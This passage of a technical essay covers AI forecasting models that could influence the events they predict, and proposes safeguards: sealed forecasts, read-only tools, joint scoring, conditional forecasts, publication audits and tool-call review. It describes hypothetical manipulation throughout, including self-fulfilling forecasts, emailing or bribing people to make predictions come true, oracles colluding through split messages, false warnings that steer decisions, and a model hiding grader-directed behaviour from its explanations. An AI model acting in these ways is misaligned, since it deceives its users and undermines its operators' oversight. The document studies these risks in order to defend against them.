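A counterfactual oracle learns to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which may differ from what happens if people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction if people saw it. The network trained only on unread predictions, and its error on those fell to zero, but the predictions people read were still wrong. For a company that would have earned 6, it predicted 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have been self-fulfilling.

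The same applies to probabilities. Suppose the struggling retailer has a 25% chance of bankruptcy if its suppliers see no forecast. The oracle learns to answer 25%, and publishing that number raises the chance to 30%, so the forecast is five points too low. A forecaster that exploited its influence would instead publish 0%, which would be 20 points too low.

A forecast made as if nobody will read it may be more useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out wrong because someone acts on them. For example, a health ministry would want to know how far an epidemic would spread if the ministry ignored the forecast. This forecast still includes whatever the ministry would do without it, so it doesn't predict what would happen if nobody intervened.

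The same work describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the system's planning. The system calculates its answer using a model of a world where nobody reads that answer, so the operator does not have to withhold real answers. This requires a planning model that the designers can edit directly, which a language model trained with GRPO lacks. The operator could ask the model to imagine that nobody will read the forecast, but language models did poorly when asked to ignore things they knew.

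Bengio and colleagues instead have the model estimate what would happen after each possible published forecast. Separate software then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after people read it. In the retailer example, that forecast is 33%. If several forecasts qualify, the software chooses between them using written rules that people can audit, and if none do, it picks the one closest to being correct. This would make published forecasts more accurate, and the model would not choose which self-fulfilling forecast to bring about. But the software depends on the model's estimates of how readers react, and sealed questions give the model no practice at making those estimates.

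Random sealing also restricts what the operator can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns to answer this usefully only if somebody tests the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast. If a company runs a trial only after reading an encouraging forecast, there will never be a result for the sealed questions.

### Tools that can only read

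Sealing does not stop a model from acting while it works on a question. If the model can send email, it can write to a company's press office before it submits its forecast. The message affects the event even if nobody sees the forecast. If the message makes the forecast come true, the attempt earns the same reward whether or not the operator seals the forecast. Sealing only 5% of questions would make such rewards less frequent, but training would still reinforce the action. A model that can write to the outside world therefore also needs limits on its tools.

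| Tools during the attempt | What the model could affect | Further precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared research or a fixed archive | Nothing outside the system | Store the recorded answers somewhere the model cannot reach |
| Live search through a controlled gateway | Search counts and page views | Exclude questions about them |
| Open browser, or code with internet access | Online forms, polls and accounts | Keep out of scored attempts |
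| Email, social media or a trading account | People's decisions and market prices | Keep out of scored attempts |

Fixed archives provide the strongest protection but lack the latest news. Developers can use live search to get that news, but it may let a model do more than read. A web address can carry text to whoever runs the site, and some sites record a vote or a confirmation when a program opens a link. A gateway can reduce this risk by opening only pages that the search engine returned, removing unusual text from addresses and refusing to log in to sites. The system in *Do Your Own Research* already sends its searches through a gateway, so a developer could enforce these rules there.

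Levy proposes an air gap, in which the forecasting model has no direct connection to the outside world. It could read whatever its operator supplied, but its only output would be the final answer. Taken literally, this rules out live search. An operator could instead have a separate program copy news and web pages to local storage every afternoon. The model could then search the copy and run simulations on a computer without internet access, but it would miss any page the program failed to copy. Levy's model forecast better with simple live tools than with archived ones, which suggests the loss could be noticeable.

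Another option is to use separate agents for search, as Mantic does, and train only the model that makes the forecast. The search agents, which have internet access, then receive no reward based on the outcome. They still need restricted tools, because an agent can cause trouble even without this training.

A forecaster behind an air gap can still affect the world through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of safe answers. A forecaster limited to whole percentages would have 101 possible answers, too few to convey a persuasive argument or a hidden message. But the number could alarm a retailer's suppliers, and the forecaster's customers would lose the written reasons that help them judge a forecast.

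Short answers that are safe separately can also be harmful when combined. Suppose an operator considers any five-bit message safe and asks two oracles for five bits each of a ten-bit answer. If the operator can score the answer only after receiving both halves, the oracles could jointly produce a harmful message that neither could send alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and rewarding each part before asking for the next.

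### Filtering out questions that people can influence

An operator can also leave out questions whose answers are easy to change. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question suitable for a published answer if the outcome does not depend on anyone knowing the answer, or if publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. Suppose an oracle may answer only Yes or No about the retailer, and the retailer's suppliers treat these answers as forecasts of 100% and 0%. A published Yes would be right 60% of the time and a published No 80% of the time. No is also the better answer if nobody reads it, so the question is suitable.

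That test is too weak for probabilities. The retailer's chance of bankruptcy still varies between 20% and 60% depending on the forecast. A filter for probability forecasts has to ask whether anyone involved could noticeably change the chance, and it should cover three groups:

- The operator should exclude questions about its own products, finances and published forecasts.
- It should exclude questions that its users can decide, such as whether a customer's company will announce a merger.
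- It should exclude questions that the model's tools can affect, such as how many people will search for a term.

*FutureWorld* has a language model check each question against three criteria, none of which concerns influence. Adding a check for influence would require a list of customers and tools, because nobody can tell from a question's wording who will read the forecast. This check should run before the model forecasts, because removing questions after their outcomes are known could bias the remaining set.

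If a tenth of the 500 daily questions were open to influence, a perfect filter would remove 50 a day, and the operator could easily replace them from the unused candidates. A filter that caught 80% would miss ten a day. If 5% of questions were sealed at random, about one missed question would enter training every two days.

The larger drawback is that the model loses practice at forecasting decisions by executives and officials, because customers are often willing to pay for those forecasts. The operator can recover much of the skill by training the model on past decisions of the same kind. None of the training experiments compared models with and without such a filter, so the size of the loss is unknown.

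### A safer daily loop

The measures work best together. A redesigned version of *FutureWorld*'s daily cycle could run as follows:

1. The software collects candidate questions and applies the three existing filters and the new one for influence. It saves the questions that fail the new filter for archived training after they resolve.
2. It groups related questions, so that every question about tomorrow's temperature in Dallas is in the same group, and selects 500. *FutureWorld* already uses a clustering program to find similar questions, which could do much of this work.
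3. At 20:00, the model makes four attempts at each question, using only a search gateway that also blocks the operator's own published forecasts. The software stores the results where neither staff nor customers can read them.
4. After the last attempt, a random number generator picks whole groups until about 25 questions are sealed. The software publishes the forecasts for the other 475.
5. Until a sealed question resolves, all the operator's products refuse to forecast it or anything in its group. Otherwise a customer could get the hidden number by asking the same model.
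6. At 20:30 the next day, scripts look up the answers. If they cannot find one, the question stays sealed and they try again later.
7. GRPO updates the model on the resolved sealed questions alone. The operator uses archived questions to choose between versions and never uses the scores of published forecasts.

The sixth step also reduces the bias from discarding questions whose answers come late. *FutureWorld*'s separate daily benchmark already waits two days for answers, which increases the share of questions it can score. If repeated attempts eventually found nearly every answer, the 25 sealed questions would produce close to 25 results. Collecting as many results as the original did in eight days would then take about 103 days instead of 160.

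When a question stays open for several weeks, the operator has to keep every forecast on it sealed until it resolves. If the operator hid Monday's forecast but published Tuesday's, readers would learn almost the same number before the event.

### Gaps that remain

Grouping questions will not catch every connection between them. Suppose the operator seals a question about whether the retailer will go bankrupt this year, but publishes an 80% chance that it will miss a bond payment in June. Suppliers can infer that bankruptcy is more likely, and their reaction changes the outcome of the sealed question. The update then teaches the model to anticipate the effects of its own published forecasts. It does not directly reward the bond forecast, because the attempts that produced that forecast are not part of the update. However, if the operator chose between versions of the model by their scores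 on sealed questions, it could favor one whose published forecasts made the sealed events more predictable. The seventh step uses archived questions for this reason.

Forecasters that different companies build on the same base model create a similar problem, because they may produce nearly the same number for a question. If one company seals its forecast and another publishes, people react as if they had seen both. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* warns that separate oracles could learn from the effects of one another's unerased answers and eventually make manipulative predictions. Companies could prevent this by using the same random list of sealed questions, but competitors have little reason to coordinate. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn operators not to ask a second oracle a question whose first answer was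 erased, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of several interacting predictors to future work.

A model may also behave differently after the operator deploys it in new conditions. Christiano's argument applies to published forecasts only while they come from the same random process as the sealed ones. If the operator later stops sealing forecasts, adds an email tool or sells the forecasts to people who can decide the outcomes, the model may notice the change. Its record on sealed questions would then be weak evidence of how it will behave. Adding an email tool is the most serious of these changes, because the model has never practiced using one and the operator has never seen how it would use one.

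## Safeguards in scoring, and tests for influence

An operator that seals its forecasts loses part of its training data or part of its product. If it wants to publish a forecast and also train on it, it can instead change the scoring rule so that influencing the event no longer improves the score. With either safeguard, it still needs to check whether its forecasts or tools influence events.

### Forecasters that compete for a fixed total

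Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster's reward is its own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities p and r for an event whose true probability is q. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who answers p has an expected lead of

[(r − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]
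= (r − q)² − (p − q)²

Under an ordinary score, forecasters do better on predictable events because the remaining uncertainty, q(1 − q), is small. Here that term counts equally against both forecasters and cancels, so a change that makes the event easier or harder to predict for everyone improves neither forecaster's score.

The struggling retailer example shows how this could work for published forecasts. The operator publishes one model's forecast, shows it to a second model, and keeps the second model's answer secret until the question resolves. If the first model publishes 0%, the chance of bankruptcy is 20%, so the second model answers 20% and leads by 0.04. The first model can avoid losing only by publishing 33%, the self-fulfilling forecast.

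Hudson's companion post, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, shows more generally that if a self-fulfilling forecast exists, all the forecasters end up predicting the same one. If there are several, the score does not favor any of them. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all earn the same score, even though the bank's customers would want 10%. The operator also has to decide in advance which model's forecast to publish, because the result can fail if it picks one at random after both have answered.

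### Honest advice about actions

Hudson's main theorem is about readers who use forecasts to decide what to do. In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be correct, because a forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the care.

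The unit could ask for two conditional forecasts instead, one for each choice. If the forecaster honestly answers 20% with the care and 90% without, the unit gives the care and the expected Brier score is 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that the care would raise the risk to 95%, the unit withholds it, and the honest forecast of 90% earns a better expected score of 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie because no patient receives the care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no score that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best.

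Hudson avoids the problem by adding a second forecaster and a rule for the reader. For each action, the reader believes whichever forecast makes that action look better. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own answers, the reader takes the action it would have chosen knowing the true probabilities. The forecasts for that action are also honest. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and it starts from the fact that each has an expected score of zero in equilibrium. It then rules out two kinds of lie:

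- Suppose a forecaster makes a bad action look good and the reader takes it. A rival could tell the truth about that action without changing the decision, and would outscore the liar.
- Suppose the forecasters make the best action look bad. One of them could tell the truth, which would lead the reader to take the action, and would again win.

Suppose both forecasters in the hospital example claim that the risk with the care is 95%. If either one switches to 20%, the unit gives the care and that forecaster leads by 0.56.

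If the rule seems to require too much trust, a reader who ranks actions by expected benefit can average two forecasts instead. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecast may not shift the average enough to expose a lie. Hudson's preprint shows that averaging still works if the honest forecasters can coordinate their forecasts.

Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind gives the guarantee, and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. But Metaculus' peer score has the same zero-sum form, although prizes for top places weaken its incentive to be honest.

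### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation. A randomly initialized neural network used eight background variables to set the true probabilities of eight outcomes for each of eight actions. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences saw the forecasts and favored the actions that looked best. Hudson trained the forecasting models on a log score and let each update account for the forecast's effect on the decision, so training directly rewarded manipulation.

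One group of models trained this way without any safeguard. In a second group, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In a third, Hudson randomly switched off parts of each model to get two slightly different forecasts, and scored them against each other.

Models trained without a safeguard became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Both kinds of competition prevented this, and the differences were statistically significant.

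A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Removing the reward for manipulation, as training on past events does, made them manipulate less. Competition against an identical copy worked about equally well, while competition between two different models reduced manipulation faster and further. Hudson suggests that small disagreements reward the more accurate model for getting its action chosen.

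If a base model already tends to manipulate, training with competition might therefore remove more of that tendency than training with archived questions alone. However, the simulated decision-maker reacted immediately to every forecast, and the training program could calculate the reaction exactly. Real readers would provide much weaker feedback, and Hudson has not tested the method on real-world data.

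### When competition fails

The forecasters need similar information. Suppose the rival in the hospital example has no information and always answers 50%, which gives it a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the hospital does. The informed forecaster leads by 0.09 if the patient gets the care and by 0.16 if not, so it again gains 0.07 by steering the hospital away from treatment. More generally, a forecaster gains by steering towards events it can predict better than its rival can. Hudson hopes that equally capable models would have similar beliefs, which would make such opportunities small and hard to find.

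Two copies of one model given the same research come closest to meeting this requirement. But if each copy expects the other to answer exactly as it does, it expects a score of zero whether it lies or not. The score encourages honesty only if each copy treats the other's answer as fixed. Hudson enforced this in simulation by freezing one copy during the update, but considers it an open problem to ensure that a capable model reasons this way by itself.

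Two forecasters cannot both raise their scores by colluding, because one's gain is the other's loss. They could still collude if they had acquired another goal that outweighed their scores, such as steering the reader towards a particular action.

Competition also offers little protection if the forecasters can act. A commenter on Hudson's post describes a forecaster that bribes the leading presidential candidate to drop out and then predicts that the other will win. Hudson agrees that the scoring would reward this. Joint scoring therefore suits models that can only read and answer, and does not replace restrictions on tools.

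### How GRPO's group average compares

GRPO already includes something like this competition. With four attempts, an attempt's advantage is exactly three-quarters of the difference between its reward and the average reward of the other three, so gains from predictability also cancel when the attempts share one outcome.

The four attempts come from the same model, though, so they are not independent. If all four repeat the same false warning, they get equal rewards and the update doesn't correct the mistake. A separately trained competitor could gain by exposing it. GRPO also doesn't make the reader try the action that one optimistic attempt recommends, so a false warning may never be tested.

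The protection from the group average does not apply when developers choose between versions of a model by their live scores, unless all the versions forecast the same questions. In that case, any gain in predictability helps them all.

### Asking for conditional forecasts

Conditional forecasts can be useful without a second forecaster. Boeken and colleagues study forecasts that state an event's probability given the factors through which the forecast would affect the event. Climate scientists do something similar when they project temperatures under several emission scenarios.

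Suppose the retailer has a 20% chance of bankruptcy if suppliers keep their usual terms and a 60% chance if they demand payment in advance. A forecaster that publishes both numbers is correct however the suppliers react. In the stylized epidemic, where no single forecast could be right, the correct answer is that the wave will occur unless people practice social distancing.

The conditions have to cover every path from the forecast to the event. If the retailer's bank also reads the forecast and cuts its credit, the probabilities will be wrong even when the suppliers behave as described. Hidden common causes are a subtler problem. A supplier that demands advance payment despite a reassuring forecast probably has bad news about the retailer, so the same demand means something different after an alarming forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only which factors affect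 which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditions cut off all such connections. They acknowledge that this may be hard to justify in practice.

Such forecasts would also make retraining more stable. The pre-eclampsia score drifted because doctors treated the women it flagged. A model that predicts both the risk with aspirin and the risk without it could learn from those same patients without mistaking the treatment's effect for a low underlying risk. This would require that similar women continue to receive each option and that the model account for why doctors chose one or the other.

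As the hospital example showed, a score may not reward a correct answer even when one exists. In another example, from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster invents a terrible traffic jam on a hard-to-predict road. Drivers take a more predictable road instead, so nobody tests the false forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if readers may respond in any way, essentially no ordinary proper score can guarantee honest conditional forecasts. This holds even if every response always has some chance of happening.

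They propose two fixes. The first is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for the reader, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be too small to make a worse action worthwhile. Suppose the forecaster in the hospital example gets 1 point if the patient survives, plus 0.5 × (1 − Brier score). Honest forecasts lead to the care and earn 1.22 points on average, while the false warning earns 0.56.

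This works for a forecaster that can only advise, but it gives the forecaster a direct stake in the event. A forecaster with an email tool would have a reason to bring about whatever outcome the reader wants. Somebody also has to express the reader's preferences as numbers. Hudson considers this too difficult in general, and warns that if the reader reports its satisfaction afterwards, the forecaster could gain by bribing or threatening the reader.

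The other repair is to score only the forecaster's error and leave out the uncertainty it could not avoid. To do this, the operator needs several outcomes that follow the same forecast under the same condition. If the forecast is f and a share h of n cases resolve Yes, the penalty is

(h − f)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in h. Suppose the forecaster predicts a 20% risk for 50 patients who receive the care, and 12 of them die. The penalty is −0.002, meaning that the gap between the forecast and the results is no larger than chance would be expected to produce. A forecast of 40% would have a penalty of 0.022. Steering patients towards a more predictable treatment no longer improves the expected score. This method needs repeated events, so it could work for hospital patients or daily temperatures but not for a one-off question like whether the United States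 would attack Venezuela.

Boeken and colleagues tested their estimates on synthetic data. Language models' weakness at conditional forecasts would be a further difficulty.

### A randomized publication audit

Changing the score does not show whether forecasts influence events. An operator could test this by publishing a random half of its forecasts, withholding the rest until the questions resolve, and comparing the outcomes. Because the split is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike.

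To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²

questions in each group, where p is the base rate and d the shift. The table uses a base rate of 30%. The last column assumes *FutureWorld*'s 500 questions a day and its discard rate, which would leave about 161 usable questions per group.

| Shift caused by publishing | Questions per group | Days at *FutureWorld*'s volume |
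|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 33,000 | 205 |
| 2 points | 8,200 | 51 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 8 |
| 10 points | 330 | 2 |

The audit can therefore estimate the average effect for a type of question, such as which words will be used in earnings calls, but it cannot show whether a forecast changed one particular call. It works best on types of question where influence is plausible and readers can act on the forecasts. Including weather questions, which forecasts cannot influence, would dilute the measured effect.

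An operator that already seals some forecasts for training can use them as the withheld group, but the test is slow if that group is small. An operator that seals only 5% of its questions needs about 4,300 sealed questions, or 270 days, to detect a two-point shift.

Comparing the overall Yes rates of published and withheld questions could miss influence, because the effects may cancel out if high forecasts make events more likely and low forecasts make them less likely. The operator should therefore group the questions by forecast before looking at the outcomes, and compare published with withheld questions within each group. Each group needs as many questions as a single overall comparison would.

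A published forecast can also affect a related question whose forecast was withheld, which makes published and withheld questions look more alike than they should. Randomizing whole groups of related questions reduces this problem, but correlated outcomes provide less information than the same number of independent ones. With five questions per group and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, the audit would need 80% more questions, or about 14,800 published and 14,800 withheld, to detect a two-point shift. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge the same weakness in their own sample-size calculation, which assumes independent markets.

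The closest published method, from *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), randomly assigns the predictions themselves and compares the resulting outcomes. A developer can do this while collecting data, before training a model. The paper also identifies settings where the method would need too many cases to be practical.

Publishing random numbers as forecasts would be misleading and possibly dangerous, for example if the question is about a bank run. It might also reveal little about influence. With an influence strength of 0.02, randomly publishing 10% or 90% would shift outcomes by 1.6 percentage points, which takes about 12,900 questions per group to detect. Randomly adding or subtracting just five points from an honest forecast would be less misleading, but it would shift outcomes by only 0.2 points, which takes more than 800,000 questions per group to detect.

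Some methods test for influence using a deployed model's ordinary records. Fybish and Susnjak describe one that uses a model's past predictions as an input when predicting the outcomes. This works only if the records contain enough information to separate the predictions' effect from other causes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) introduces a method for detecting when a model's own predictions have changed a stream of data. Ordinary detectors can show that the data have changed, but not that the predictions caused it. The new detector was tested on generated data and on three datasets with artificially added effects, so its performance on news events is unknown.

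### Does the model respond to being published?

A publication audit measures how readers react to a forecast, but a reaction doesn't prove manipulation, because honest forecasts can move readers too. To look for manipulation by the model, an operator could ask it the same questions twice, saying once that the forecast will be public and once that it will stay sealed. This test doesn't require knowing how the events turn out. If repeated answers typically vary by ten points, about 1,600 answers under each condition would be enough to detect an average difference of one point.

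An honest model can give different answers to the sealed and public versions. If the retailer has a 25% chance of bankruptcy when no forecast appears, the model should answer 25% for the sealed version and 33% for the public one. An answer of 0% for the public version would be suspicious. The operator should also keep these trials out of training, because the model should not know during training which forecasts will count. A capable model might recognize the test, so a clean result would be only moderate evidence of honesty.

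### Reviewing tool calls

Publishing or withholding a forecast does not affect what the model did while preparing it. If the model emailed companies during that time, the emails could influence outcomes equally in the published and withheld groups, and the audit would show no difference. An operator could test whether a particular tool influences outcomes by disabling it on a random half of the questions. However, a tool that can contact people is dangerous enough that the operator should first inspect how the model uses it.

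The software should record every tool call, including the full text of messages, forms and web addresses, in a place the model cannot edit. A program can check every record and block any call outside an approved list. It can also compare each call with the question to catch calls that could affect the outcome, such as a search for a term whose search volume will settle the answer.

Human reviewers can then read the flagged attempts and a random sample of the rest. If one attempt in a thousand contains an improper action that the program missed, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. *FutureWorld* produces 2,000 attempts a day, so this is a large but manageable job. Reviewers should give more weight to the model's actions than to its explanation, because in the o3 tests by Højmark and colleagues, the model acted on its grader's preferences more often than it mentioned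 the grader.

Some cases will remain ambiguous. A truthful question to a company's press office may be ordinary research, even if it prompts an announcement. Reviewers can identify the contact, but they may need to ask the company whether the message affected its decision. Foresight Arena can store and publish its agents' reasoning, which helps outsiders review the agents, but a complete record of their actions would be more useful for finding influence.

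### Trading bans and proof of timing

An operator should also ban itself, its staff and its agents from trading on the questions it forecasts. Otherwise a large bet could give employees a reason to publish a misleading forecast. Coinbase similarly bars its employees from trading in markets about the company. Foresight Arena's agents forecast Polymarket questions without trading on them, but this does not stop their owners from trading.

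A company whose main business is trading would lose its product under the ban. It could instead keep its trading model separate, publish nothing from it and give it no tools that contact anyone. A forecasting company could still test its model against market prices without placing bets, but it would lose the income from betting and the evidence that real profits provide.

Finally, outsiders need proof that the operator did not rewrite its forecasts or choose the audit groups after seeing the results. Posting a hash of a forecast before the deadline, a method Foresight Arena already uses, can prove that the forecast existed by then.

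A hash does not prove that nobody saw the forecast, or that the operator made only one. An operator could commit to 100 different forecasts and later reveal the best. To prevent this, the operator should put the complete list of questions and forecasts into a single commitment before each round, then use a public random number drawn afterwards to decide which forecasts to publish. Unlike Foresight Arena's agents, the operator would also have to keep each withheld forecast secret until its question resolved.
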